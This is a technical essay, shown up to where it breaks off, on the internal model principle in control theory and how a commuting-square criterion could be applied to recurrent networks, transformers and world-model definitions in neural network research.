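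If the required signal is not a polynomial, it may contain infinitely many harmonics, and then no finite linear model can generate it exactly. Byrnes and Isidori (2003), in *Nonlinear Internal Models for Output Regulation*, therefore allow the signal to satisfy a nonlinear differential equation instead of a linear one. Byrnes, Isidori and colleagues (2005) dropped the separate assumption that an immersion exists and showed that a suitable controller exists as long as certain internal motions of the plant and exosystem stay bounded.

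Eigenvalues are even less informative in the general construction that Bin and colleagues describe. Its state η follows dη/dt = Mη + Nu, where u is the control signal, and on target a function γ recovers that signal from the state, u = γ(η). If the exosystem has n numbers, 2n + 2 are enough for η, so six are enough for the alternating current. The designer can choose almost any matrix M whose motions die out fast enough, so the eigenvalues of M reflect that choice. The exosystem's motion appears only when γ feeds the signal back. The proof shows that γ exists but doesn't give a formula for it.

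The case for expecting an internal model is also weaker for nonlinear plants, because it rests on the requirement that the error stay at zero despite changes in the plant. Bin and colleagues report a proof that no finite-dimensional controller can meet this requirement under arbitrary changes to a nonlinear plant. They call the requirement unrealistic and favor approximate designs. *Data-driven Internal Model Control for Output Regulation* (2025) uses an approximate design that gives the controller copies of an enlarged exosystem, the "k-fold exosystem", instead of the original.

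### Adaptation without a separate controller

A living cell regulates itself, but no part of it is obviously the controller. Sontag (2003), in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, proves a version of the principle for such systems. The system has an input u, such as a nutrient concentration, and an output y. It *adapts* to a class of inputs if, for every input in the class and every starting state, its state stays bounded and y returns to the same normal value, which we can take to be zero.

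Adaptation alone does not imply an internal model, because a system whose output is always zero adapts to every input without containing a model. Francis and Wonham excluded such systems by requiring robustness. Sontag considers robustness hard to check in a cell and instead requires *signal detection*, which means that sudden changes in the input must affect the output before it settles back. Ideally, a cruise control keeps the driver from noticing the start of a hill, whereas many organisms need to notice a change before returning to normal.

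The theorem covers systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + u g(x) with y = h(x), where f, g and h are smooth. For these systems, signal detection means that if we differentiate y repeatedly with respect to time, the input u first appears in the r-th derivative, with the same r in every state, and is multiplied by a factor that is never zero. An observer could therefore calculate the present input from the system's state and the r-th derivative of its output.

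Sontag also assumes that the exosystem keeps returning arbitrarily close to each of its states, which allows constants and sinusoids but excludes signals that grow steadily. Two technical assumptions concern r directions of movement in the state space, calculated from f, g and h. The first is that each direction can be followed indefinitely, and the second is that following any two of them in either order leads to the same state. Linear systems always meet both assumptions, but Sontag calls them "quite strong" for nonlinear systems, especially the second. Without them, weaker results still hold, in which the conclusion applies only near a given state or the internal model also receives derivatives of y.

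Under these assumptions, a smooth, reversible change of coordinates replaces x with two groups of variables, z₁ and z₂. The output y depends only on z₁. The second group follows dz₂/dt = f₂(y, z₂), so its only input is y. When y is zero, z₂ runs by itself and can generate every input in the class.

For each input in the class, the system has a motion along which y is exactly zero at all times. All derivatives of y are then zero too, including the r-th, which has the form b + au with a never zero, so the input is u = −b/a. In the new coordinates, z₁ is zero along this motion, so b and a depend only on z₂, and therefore so does the input. For linear systems, Sontag then derives TS = GT with a one-to-one T, provided that the exosystem's signal determines its state.

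Bin and colleagues work through an example from cell biology, a circuit in which the input raises the output directly and lowers it through an intermediate substance. With all constants set to 1, the amount x of this substance and the output y follow

dx/dt = u − x and dy/dt = u/x − y.

For any constant input u, x settles at u and y settles at 1, so the circuit adapts. If the input jumps from 1 to 2, y rises at first and then returns to 1 as x climbs to 2. The combination z₂ = y − log x is an integrator, although neither equation looks like one. It changes at the rate 1 − y, because the terms containing u cancel, so it keeps a running total of the error, as in the cruise control. After the input jumps to 2, z₂ goes from 1 to about 0.31. Once y is back at 1, the input equals exp(1 − z₂).

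The example also shows that the change of coordinates implies little about mechanism. The output y does not feed back to x, the substance that records the input. Instead, x follows the input, much as the lamp panel follows its sensor, and decays to zero if the input falls to zero. The theorem does not cover that case, because the output leaves its normal value. While the output stays at its normal value, z₂ behaves exactly as an integrator should, even though it depends on x, which the input continuously maintains.

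## How can the criterion be written for a trained network?

Anyone who has the weights of a trained network knows its update rule exactly. For a recurrent network, the rule has the form

h' = F(h, u),

where h is the hidden state, u is the input and h' is the next hidden state. A researcher can run this rule from any hidden state and with any input, including inputs that never occur in practice, which a biologist can't do with a cell. But the weights do not show which outside process the rule might match. To apply the criterion, the researcher has to make four choices that an engineer's wiring diagram would mostly settle.

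### From the commuting square to an equation about F

The outside process needs a state w and its own update rule, w' = s(w), like the phase of the four-phase road. If a network tracks only whether the road slopes at all, it should be compared with the two-state machine that alternates between "slope" and "level". A comparison with all four phases would find no match.

The network's state h must be complete. For example, a recurrent network with two layers carries two lists of numbers, and if the researcher left one out, the next state would depend on something outside h.

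The researcher must also choose the operating conditions, meaning the hidden states and inputs for which the equation should hold. A network usually has no target set like the one in Wonham's theorem, so the obvious substitute is the set of hidden states it reaches on a given kind of data after it settles. Settling has a precise definition in reservoir computing, which drives a fixed recurrent network with a signal and trains only its output. *Reservoir Computing With Dynamical Systems* (2021) calls it *generalized synchronization* and defines it by a map from the states of the driving process to the states of the network. This resembles the state-for-state match that Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate for controllers, but it is easy to test in a network. *Using Echo-State Networks to Reproduce Rare Events in Chaotic Systems* (2025) describes a test in which two copies of the network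 start in different states and receive the same input. If they end up in the same state, the starting state no longer matters. *Generalised Synchronisations, Embeddings, and Approximations for Continuous Time Reservoir Computers* (Hart, 2022) shows that several such maps can exist at once. The starting state can then have a lasting effect, like the idle switch in the four-phase controller.

The remaining choice is the class of maps g that connect the two systems. Wonham's map is easier to use for networks if its direction is reversed, so that g runs from hidden states to world states, because a network whose hidden state consists of hundreds of numbers may have many hidden states for the same phase. The class might contain only linear maps, or small neural networks as well. It should not be too large, since a very flexible g could itself perform the computation that the network is supposed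 to perform.

The criterion is then

g(F(h, u)) = s(g(h)).

This is the commuting square with the network's update along the top, the world's update along the bottom and g down both sides. If the equation holds throughout the operating conditions and g reaches every world state, the world is a quotient of the network's settled behaviour.

### When input arrives at every step

The input u appears only on the left side of this equation. Unlike the error that Wonham's controller receives, a network's input does not disappear when the network performs well. A language model, for example, receives the next word even when it predicted that word correctly. How to handle this input depends on what information it carries.

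In some tasks the input is a command that changes the world, such as "one phase forward" or "one phase back". The world's update then needs the command too, and the equation becomes

g(F(h, u)) = s(g(h), a),

where a is the command that u stands for. (This is the map on inputs in Baltieri and colleagues' definition, and like theirs it may depend on the state.) A single command does not reveal the phase, so a recurrent network can satisfy this equation with an accurate g only if it carries the phase from step to step.

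In other tasks the input is an observation of the world. The lamp panel then satisfies the original equation on all ordinary data, because its sensor always supplies the right lamp. We could also require the equation to hold for mismatched inputs, such as the hidden state for phase 1 with the sensor reading for phase 3. That would exclude the panel, but also any network that sensibly corrects its state when an observation contradicts it. A better test is what the network does when the observations stop.

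### Commutation error and open-loop runs

The equation will almost never hold exactly in a trained network, because training stops when the outputs are good enough and computers round their numbers. The *commutation error* is the average distance between g(F(h, u)) and s(g(h)) on held-out sequences, which the researcher did not use to fit g.

In *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020) trained networks to minimize an error of this kind. One network maps each state of a simulated environment to a list of numbers, and another predicts how each action changes that list. Training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the list the first network produces for the actual next state. This error can be zero even if the first network maps every state to the same list, so the training objective also penalizes predictions that are too close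 to the lists for randomly chosen other states.

The same problem arises when s is known and the researcher fits only g. If the world rotates around a point and g maps every hidden state to that point, the commutation error is zero. The researcher must therefore also check the reading error, the distance between g(h) and the true world state.

But a small reading error almost guarantees a small commutation error. Suppose that g(h) is always within δ of the true state, and that the world's update preserves distances, as a rotation does. Then g(h') and s(g(h)) are both within δ of the true next state, so they are at most 2δ apart. On ordinary data, the one-step commutation error therefore adds little to what an accurate probe already shows.

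An *open-loop run* is more informative. The researcher lets the network settle, cuts the input or holds it constant, and lets the hidden state evolve for k steps. The researcher can then compare the final reading with the result of applying the world's update k times to the reading at the start of those steps.

Small errors can accumulate over such a run. Let ε be the largest one-step error without input, and suppose that the world's update multiplies distances by at most L. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most ε, so after k steps the error is at most

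ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) gives a similar result in which L describes the learned update instead of the world's. If L is below 1, the error remains controlled. If L is 1, the error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. If L is above 1, the bound on the error grows geometrically.

### A world that turns 30 degrees and a network that turns 29

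Suppose the world is a point that moves 30 degrees around a circle of radius 1 at each step. A network running open-loop moves its own point by 29 degrees per step, and g reads off that point's position. If both start in the same place, they are 1 degree apart after one step, which is a distance of only 0.0175. After 90 steps, the phase error is 90 degrees and the points are 1.41 apart. Since a rotation has L = 1, the bound for 90 steps is 90 × 0.0175 = 1.57, slightly more than the actual distance.

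The result of the exact criterion depends on the class of maps allowed for g. The two rotations have different eigenvalues, so the only linear map that satisfies the criterion sends everything to the centre of the circle. But a nonlinear map that multiplies the network's angle by 150 also satisfies it exactly, because it turns each 29-degree step into 4,350 degrees, which is twelve full turns plus 30 degrees. This map also turns a 1-degree disturbance in the network into a 150-degree error in the reading, so few people would accept it as evidence of a model.

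Suppose the network observes the world and removes a fifth of its phase error at each step. If the error is x degrees before a step, it is 0.8x + 1 degrees afterwards, because the correction removes 0.2x and the slower turn adds 1. The error settles at 5 degrees, where these two effects cancel. A decoder that distinguishes twelve phases spaced 30 degrees apart is right as long as the error stays below 15 degrees. It never fails with the correction, but would begin to fail after 15 steps in an open-loop run. A probe could also learn to add the missing 5 degrees and read the phase exactly.

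While the observations continue, the commutation error doesn't reveal the slower turn either. Once the network is a constant 5 degrees behind, its point moves 30 degrees at each step, 29 by itself and 1 through the correction, so the commutation error is zero. In general, a network that turns r degrees by itself and removes a fraction q of its error settles (30 − r)/q degrees behind the world. A lamp panel that shows each observation one step late has r = 0 and q = 1, so it stays 30 degrees behind. It has no rotation of its own, but it also moves 30 degrees at each step, so its commutation error is zero too.

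An open-loop run separates these systems, but the result depends on how the researcher removes the input. If the network receives the phase error as a separate signal, setting it to zero reveals the 29-degree turn. If the network instead receives the world's position and calculates the error itself, and the researcher freezes that input at the last observed position, the network will keep correcting towards it. It will come to rest 145 degrees ahead of that position, where the correction, a fifth of 145 degrees, cancels the 29-degree turn. The network would then seem to contain no rotation. Feeding the network's own position back as its input makes the correction zero, and the 29-degree turn reappears.

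A researcher who feeds a network's predictions back in as input has to count the output layer as part of the update. Suppose the lamp panel has an output layer that has learned to predict the next phase from the present lamp. If each prediction becomes the next input, the panel will step through the phases correctly, but only because the output layer contains the rotation. The same applies to a language model that generates text, since each word it produces becomes part of its input.

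### Correction without observations

A network can also keep its errors small without observing the world. If the 29-degree network snapped to the nearest of the twelve phases after each turn, it would land on the correct phase every time, so its open-loop error would never grow.

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, study which recurrent networks can correct themselves in this way. In one of their tasks, the inputs rearrange three objects and the network must track the current arrangement. They call a network *affine* if, for a given input, the next hidden state is a matrix times the current one plus a constant. Several recent architectures are affine, including Mamba, a recurrent alternative to transformers.

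Chung and colleagues prove that an affine network which tracks the arrangement exactly cannot correct the errors that matter most, those that move the hidden state from one arrangement towards another. Some input sequences leave every arrangement unchanged, such as swapping the same two objects twice. After such a sequence, an exact network must return the hidden state for each arrangement to where it was. An affine map that leaves two points in place also leaves every point on the line between them in place, so the network cannot shrink an error along that line.

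Such errors add up over time, as in the 29-degree rotation. By Chung and colleagues' measure, the arrangement stays readable as long as the average spread of hidden states for the same arrangement is less than half the smallest separation between arrangements. The twelve-phase decoder has a similar limit of 15 degrees, which is half the spacing between phases.

The networks were trained on sequences of up to 60 inputs and tested on sequences of up to 1,000. Two types of non-affine network were at least 90 per cent accurate on all three tasks at 1,000 inputs. Results for the affine networks varied widely. A single-layer variant of Mamba reached 1,000 inputs on a two-state task but only 100 on the three-object task, while another affine network, with two layers, reached 1,000 on the three-object task. A network that cannot correct errors can therefore perform well on long sequences before it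 fails.

Chung and colleagues also added noise to the hidden state at step 20 and compared the result with an undisturbed run on the same inputs. The non-affine networks removed the disturbance selectively. This test can usefully replace an open-loop run when the inputs are commands, because cutting the inputs would change the task.

### How much mismatch is acceptable?

Researchers in other fields have long had to decide when a simplified system is close enough to the original. One of their tools is lumpability, which applies to *Markov chains*, processes that move at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. When its states are merged into groups, a chain is *ordinarily lumpable* if any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving to each group. Lumpability is the counterpart of a quotient for random processes.

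For example, suppose that at each step the road has a 10 per cent chance of staying in its present phase. The two-state machine is still valid, because climbs and descents both have a 90 per cent chance of leading to a level stretch. If the chance of staying is instead 20 per cent on descents, lumpability fails, because no single probability of leaving "slope" is correct for both climbs and descents.

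*Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (Michel and Siegle, 2024) bounds the error that such mismatches can cause. Let P be the matrix that updates the original chain and Π the matrix that updates the smaller system. A third matrix, A, spreads each state of the smaller system over the states of the original. The size of ΠA − AP, the commutation error, measures the difference between updating before spreading and spreading before updating. When the smaller system is itself a Markov chain, the error in the predicted probabilities after k steps is at most the initial error plus k times the commutation error. The tolerance for commutation error therefore depends on how far ahead the smaller system has to predict.

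Michel and Siegle also show that a commutation error of zero does not guarantee accurate predictions. A chain with a single state always commutes if A spreads that state according to the original chain's long-run probabilities. For the road with a 10 per cent chance of staying in each phase, this one-state chain assigns 25 per cent to each phase at every step. If the road is known to start in phase 0, the initial error is 1.5 out of a maximum of 2.

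Their measure uses the worst case. *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence rate, which measures the average difference per step between the two chains' behaviour. This average gives little weight to mistakes in states that the process rarely visits.

A *Markov decision process* adds actions and rewards to a Markov chain. A homomorphism between two such processes must preserve both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between groups of states. In *Approximate Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto let the translation of actions depend on the state, so that going east in one square of a symmetrical grid can correspond to going north in its mirror image. When merged states have different rewards or probabilities, Ravindran and Barto use a weighted average. For the road with different climbs and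 descents, equal weights give an 85 per cent probability of leaving "slope".

Ravindran and Barto measure the largest mismatch in rewards, K_r, and in transition probabilities, K_p. They then limit how much total reward an agent can lose if it plans with the simplified process. If δ is the range of rewards and γ is the discount factor, so that a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k as much as an immediate one, the loss is at most

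(2/(1 − γ)) × (K_r + (γ/(1 − γ)) × δ × K_p/2).

For the road, K_p is 0.1, because staying and leaving are each off by 0.05. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and match exactly. With γ = 0.5, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 2. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 9 out of 10, which guarantees almost nothing. Ravindran and Barto acknowledge that an approximate homomorphism exists between any two decision processes, so a claim that one exists is informative only if it includes the size of the mismatch. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the word even more loosely, calling two Markov chains homomorphic if their value functions, which give the expected future reward from each state, are linearly related.

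*Bisimulation metrics* measure how far apart two states are. Two states are *bisimilar* if each action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, object that a tiny change in one probability can make bisimilar states non-bisimilar. For each action, their metric computes a weighted sum of the difference in reward and the distance between the probabilities of the next states. The largest of these sums is the distance between the two states. Because the distance between the probabilities depends on the distances between the next states, the metric includes differences at all later steps. It is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar, and it limits how much their best achievable rewards can differ. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008) developed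 a related metric that is zero exactly for the states that homomorphisms merge.

These metrics ignore any difference that never affects rewards and give little weight to differences that matter only much later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 90-degree error at step 90 would have a weight of 0.9^90, less than one ten-thousandth. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) reports that essentially all such metrics in practical use rely on discounting, and that distances can become infinite without it. For a trained network, it seems clearer to state a horizon and a tolerance directly, for example that the 29-degree network stays within 15 degrees of the world for 15 open-loop steps.

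### Feedforward networks and transformers

A *feedforward* network computes its activations and output from the current input u alone, so it has no hidden state to update and cannot be run open-loop. A researcher can compare its activations on successive inputs, but this shows only whether g reads each state correctly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* proposes a criterion better suited to such networks, because it concerns how they represent states and leaves the effects of actions to future work. A feedforward network can still be part of a system that has an update, as in van der Pol and colleagues' experiments, where a second network predicts the effects of actions.

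The criterion is harder to apply to transformers, the networks behind most language models. They divide text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and calculate a list of numbers for each token position at every layer. Each list depends on the lists at the same and earlier positions in the layer below.

The list at one layer and the latest position is small enough to study easily, but it generally does not determine the list at the next position, which also depends on earlier parts of the text. Two texts could produce the same list now and different lists after the same next token, so there would be no function F. If we instead treat the layers as successive steps, the process ends at the last layer, and the update rule changes at every step because each layer has its own weights.

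The *cache* stores the intermediate results from all layers and earlier positions that the transformer needs for its next calculation. Together with the next token, the cache determines the next cache, so it is a state in the strict sense. But it keeps its old entries and grows with every token, so it does not return to an earlier state when the four-phase road returns to phase 0. The commuting square still makes sense, because g can map caches of different lengths to the same phase. However, the cache holds information about the whole text so far, so a flexible g might compute the phase itself from that record. The transformer might also recalculate the phase from the record each time instead of updating it.

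An open-loop run also works differently with a cache. The transformer needs another token to take another step, so the researcher must supply a filler token or the transformer's own prediction. A wrong prediction then stays in the cache and can affect every later step. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) studies a similar problem in models that describe the state of the world in text. Some of these models pass only the current description to the next step, while others also use a growing history of their own predictions. The descriptions lose accuracy more slowly over many steps without that history.

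## What criterion have neural network researchers proposed?

The problems that updates cause in feedforward networks and transformers disappear if a world model only has to represent the present state of the world. Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg take this approach in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They had seen heated arguments about world models in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. Their definition concerns a network's internals, not its accuracy. They consider it unhelpful to say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicts every position by looking up the moves so far in a table.

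### A square between the world and the network

The definition starts with a world W and an observation function α, which turns the state of the world into input data X. The network turns X into an output Y. A researcher cuts the network at some point and calls the activations there Z, so that one function, f₁, leads from X to Z and another, f₂, from Z to Y. Z contains a world model M if there are two simple maps, φ from W to M and g from Z to M, such that

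φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every world state w. The left side goes directly from the world to a simplified version of it, and the right side gets there through the observation and the network. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner. W is the living room, X is the camera image, Y is the command to the motors, and M is a floor plan with the robot's position on it.

This is a commuting square like the one in control theory, but none of its sides leads from one moment to the next.

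Without limits on the two maps, every network would count as containing a world model. We could let g read off any unit and define φ as "whatever property of the world makes this unit respond as it does". The equation would then hold by construction, even though the property might have no shorter description. The researcher must therefore choose φ from a class of simple functions fixed in advance.

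The map g must also be limited, because a very flexible g could itself do the computation attributed to the network. Common choices for g are linear functions, single units and small neural networks.

Deciding which functions of the world are simple is harder, unless the world is itself a mathematical object. Li and colleagues suggest using properties that a person can describe in understandable terms, with human labelers applying them in practice. They admit that this class is vague. A researcher using the control-theoretic criterion makes a similar choice when picking the world's state and update rule.

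The equation only needs to hold approximately. Li and colleagues treat an approximate match as evidence of a model that explains part of a network's behaviour, as in the Othello network, which combines an internal board with brittle heuristics.

### The sentiment neuron

Their main example is a recurrent network with 4,096 units that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). One unit turned out to track whether the text was positive or negative. On a standard set of film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

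Here W is the world in which people wrote the reviews, including their feelings, and α is the process of writing and collecting the reviews. X is the text, Z is the network's activations, and M is the writer's sentiment. A human labeler supplies φ, and g picks out the single unit.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how important the unit is. When they removed it from the classifier's inputs, accuracy on the same film reviews fell only from 92.28 to 91.77 per cent. On a set of shorter reviews, classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than one that used only the sentiment neuron. Li and colleagues call these results unclear and say the results don't affect their argument. That seems right for the definition, because g only has to find sentiment in one simple place, and other units may hold it too. But the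 results do count against Radford and colleagues' suggestion that this unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

Another of Donnelly and Roegiest's tests raises a problem for φ. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of each short review, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. The network's final state therefore seems to depend heavily on the last few words. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as an estimate of *local* sentiment. In ordinary reviews, the tone of the last few words usually matches the writer's overall opinion, so accuracy on such reviews doesn't show which of the two the unit represents.

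### Learned and emergent models

Even with simple maps, the definition admits trivial cases. If a sensor reports the phase of the four-phase road on four separate wires, a network that passes the signal along counts as containing a model of the phase. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no simple function of the input X gives the same result as g applied to the hidden state, a condition the lamp panel's model fails. If g is linear, for example, the researcher checks linear functions of X.

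Input data can contain more structure than people expect. For example, counts of which words occur near one another already contain a rough linear model of some relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers who found linear maps of world geography in language models would need to do more work to show that the models had learned them.

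Their other example uses a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. Suppose the state of a system consists of n numbers, and a network receives only one number per step, such as a single sensor reading. A researcher trains the network to predict the next reading and finds a complete copy of the system's dynamics in its hidden state, distorted only by a smooth, reversible map. By Takens's theorem, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings is generally already such a copy, so finding one in the hidden state doesn't show that the network learned anything remarkable.

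Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega (2021) give the exact conditions for the result in *Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems*. The system's states must form a compact manifold, a smooth space that is closed and bounded, of dimension n. The update must be smooth and reversible, and only finitely many states may repeat within 2n steps. A further condition concerns how the system behaves near those states. The result then holds for typical, but not all, smooth observations.

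The four-phase road is not a smooth system, but it shows how a window can work. The present slope (1, 0 or −1) does not determine the phase, but the previous and present slopes together do:

- Phase 0: (0, 1)
- Phase 1: (1, 0)
- Phase 2: (0, −1)
- Phase 3: (−1, 0)

At each step, the pair (p, c) becomes (c, −p), which is a quarter turn. The last two readings therefore form a copy of the dial before any network processes them.

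Grigoryeva and colleagues extend the theorem from windows to linear recurrent networks with random weights and at least 2n + 1 units. The hidden state of such a network is a weighted sum of past readings. They prove that, under suitable conditions, this hidden state is almost surely also a copy of the system's state, even without training. A copy found in a trained network may therefore not be a result of training. As a check, Li and colleagues suggest replacing f₁ with a random function and testing whether a simple map can still recover M, an approach based on control tasks for probes.

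A world model may also be a trivial consequence of the output. We should expect a network trained to report sentiment to represent sentiment in its activations. Li and colleagues call a model *emergent* if no simple function of the output Y reproduces it, whether or not it appears suddenly during training. A network that predicts the next slope of the road outputs "level" in both phase 0 and phase 2. That output doesn't determine the phase, so a model of all four phases inside the network would be emergent.

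### Causal and local models

A model can be both learned and emergent and still have no effect on what the network does. One half of the hidden state might contain the phase while the later layers read only the other half. Li and colleagues call a model *causally complete* if it determines the whole output, which means that there is a function φ₂ with

f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z)).

A researcher could then describe the network's output entirely in terms of M and predict what happens when someone edits M. Li and colleagues think this is possible for small artificial tasks, such as addition modulo a fixed number, but unlikely for a system like ChatGPT.

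A weaker condition concerns only one aspect of the output, such as its sentiment. If h extracts this aspect, the condition is h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)), and the aspect must vary with the input. Radford and colleagues provide some evidence that a network meets this condition. When they fixed the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1 while the network generated text, the reviews came out positive or negative accordingly, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences. The neuron does not determine the next character, so the internal model is causal but incomplete.

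Whether these equations hold can depend on which hidden states a researcher tests. Suppose both halves of a hidden state contain the phase, but the later layers use only the second half. On ordinary inputs, both halves always contain the same phase, so the equation holds even if g uses the first half. It fails when only the first half is changed. Li and colleagues therefore recommend also testing hidden states that no input produces, an idea developed further in the theory of causal abstraction.

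Li and colleagues call a model *local* if it works only for some states of the world. For example, researchers found that a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a narrow domain represented the state of the objects described, but there was no evidence that this representation mattered for other kinds of text. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. Wonham's theorem is also local in a sense, because it covers only the moments when a controller is on target.

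### Matching states and matching updates

Li and colleagues' definition matches states, whereas the control-theoretic criterion matches updates but does not test whether the input already contained the structure. Each can therefore accept systems that the other rejects.

The cruise control is a standard example of an internal model in control theory. Its running total of past errors is a linear function of its input history, so the model is not learned. Once the car is back at its set speed, the total is ten times the throttle, so the model is not emergent either.

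Suppose, similarly, that a network receives the slopes of the road and uses them to set an internal dial that keeps turning correctly when the input stops. The network has an internal model of the road in the control-theoretic sense. But the last two slopes already give the dial's position, so by Li and colleagues' condition the model is not learned. This condition seems to leave out something the network did acquire, which is a rule for continuing without new readings. A window of recent readings can't be updated without them. Testing whether training produced an internal model would require finding out where that rule came from, as well as whether the input reveals the state.

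The opposite case is a feedforward network that recognizes the phase from photographs of the road. There may be no linear function of the pixels that can do this, so the model can count as learned even though the network has no update of its own.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, combine the two approaches for systems that predict the effects of actions. Let r map each world state to the network's representation of it. They call a model *faithful* if r is one-to-one and the commuting square holds for every state and action when the network's own prediction is used as the update. The one-to-one condition is stricter than anything in Li and colleagues' definition. If the world's state includes the colour of the furniture, a robot's floor plan that omits colour would not meet this condition.

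They also show why recovering the state accurately is not enough. In a simulated task where a moving cart must swing up a pole and balance it, they used the true state as the representation and added noise to the predicted updates. Probes still recovered the state perfectly at every noise level, but a controller that planned with these predictions earned less reward as the noise increased.

Yang (2026), in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, proposes a further requirement for language models, based on fitting a map between hidden states for each action, such as filling a container with red liquid. Each map must also work for containers left out of the fitting, and the maps for successive actions must combine correctly. If someone fills a green container with red and then with blue, a probe may correctly read "blue" from the combined prediction even though the predicted hidden state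 is far from the real one. Yang treats whether a network causally uses information about a state as a separate question, since it may do so without having a reusable map for each action.

### Recovering the variables behind the data

These definitions help to examine an existing network, whereas Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, study which conditions would lead a network to learn a world model. They assume that latent (hidden) variables z generate the data x through a reversible function. A representation Φ learns the world model "up to" a class of transformations if Φ(x) = T(z) for some T in that class, with the same T for all data. The class must be simple, because if it contained every reversible function, any representation that kept all the information would qualify. Zhang and colleagues require the representation to capture all the latent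 variables, while Li and colleagues accept a model of a single aspect of the world.

Data alone cannot identify these variables. A suitable function can turn them into independent variables with a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Rotating the Gaussian variables leaves their distribution unchanged, and reversing the function then gives a new set of variables with the same distribution as the originals. The new variables explain the data equally well, but each may be a complicated mixture of the true ones.

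Zhang and colleagues answer that neural networks tend to learn simple functions. To measure simplicity, they write all variables as strings of +1s and −1s, since computers store everything as bits. Any function of such variables can be written as a weighted sum of their products, and its *degree* is the largest number of variables in any of these products. They assume that, among all the ways to perform its tasks perfectly, a network learns the one with the lowest total degree, counting both the representation and the functions that use it.

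For a single task, learning a representation first provably never has a lower total degree than solving the task directly. With many tasks, a shared representation can lower the total degree. If there are d latent variables, it does so when it reduces the degrees of the individual tasks by a combined amount greater than d².

This does not yet favour the right representation, as the four-phase road shows. Let a be +1 on slopes and −1 on level stretches, and let b be +1 in phases 0 and 1 and −1 in phases 2 and 3. The pair a and b determines the phase, and so does the pair a and ab. A task that requires b has degree 1 with the first pair and degree 2 with the second, because b = a × ab. For a task that requires ab, the degrees are reversed. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all possible tasks are equally common, every representation that keeps all the information has the same average degree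 in the long run.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables are even slightly more common than others, the representation with the lowest degree recovers every latent variable as the number of tasks grows without limit. The recovered variables may differ from the true ones in order and sign.

This result depends heavily on the assumption about tasks. If a and b are the true variables, the theorem requires more tasks to be simple in a and b than in a and ab. It also requires some tasks of degree 1, whose outputs are the latent variables themselves. Li and colleagues' condition of emergence is meant to exclude models that people can read from the output in this way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the limitation but point out that degree-1 tasks can be extremely rare, and they conjecture that many settings do not need them.

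A real network's bias toward simplicity also depends on its architecture. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network whose components make the wrong functions easy to represent can learn the wrong variables. In a small experiment, they trained networks to fit polynomials and replaced half of the usual activation functions with ones that return their input or its square. The modified networks were much more accurate outside the range of the training data.

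Zhang and colleagues' framework has no updates, but *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) considers pairs of successive observations. LeJEPA is a training method that gives successive observations similar representations while keeping the distribution of all representations Gaussian. Suppose the latent variables are independent and Gaussian, and that at each step they all shrink by the same factor and receive fresh noise. Klindt and colleagues prove that the best representation is then a rotation (or mirror image) of the latent variables and follows the same update rule.

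The commuting square therefore holds in a probabilistic sense, but it does so for every rotation, so we cannot tell from matching updates which number in the representation stands for which variable in the world. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity with another preference for simplicity, choosing the rotation for which the observed quantities depend on as few of the representation's numbers as possible. If no two latent variables affect exactly the same observed quantities, and certain effects do not cancel out, this recovers the variables up to order and sign, as in Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

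Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only Gaussian ones allow this kind of linear recovery. In a test with a simulated two-jointed arm, the representation explained up to 95 per cent of the variation in the joint angles when the movements were Gaussian. On trajectories from an agent trained to control the arm, it never explained more than 50 per cent of the variation overall.

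## How does a structural criterion differ from probing accuracy and mutual information?

A score such as 50 per cent shows how much of the world's state a researcher can recover from a network, but not which part is missing. For a criterion about updates, which part is missing can matter more than how much is recovered.

Suppose the four phases of the road are equally common and a network can store only one bit. Code A stores whether the phase is odd or even. Code B stores whether the phase is in the first half of the cycle, {0, 1}, or the second, {2, 3}. Each code carries one of the two bits needed to specify the phase. A probe that predicts the phase is also equally accurate on both codes, at 50 per cent, because the stored bit leaves two equally likely candidates.

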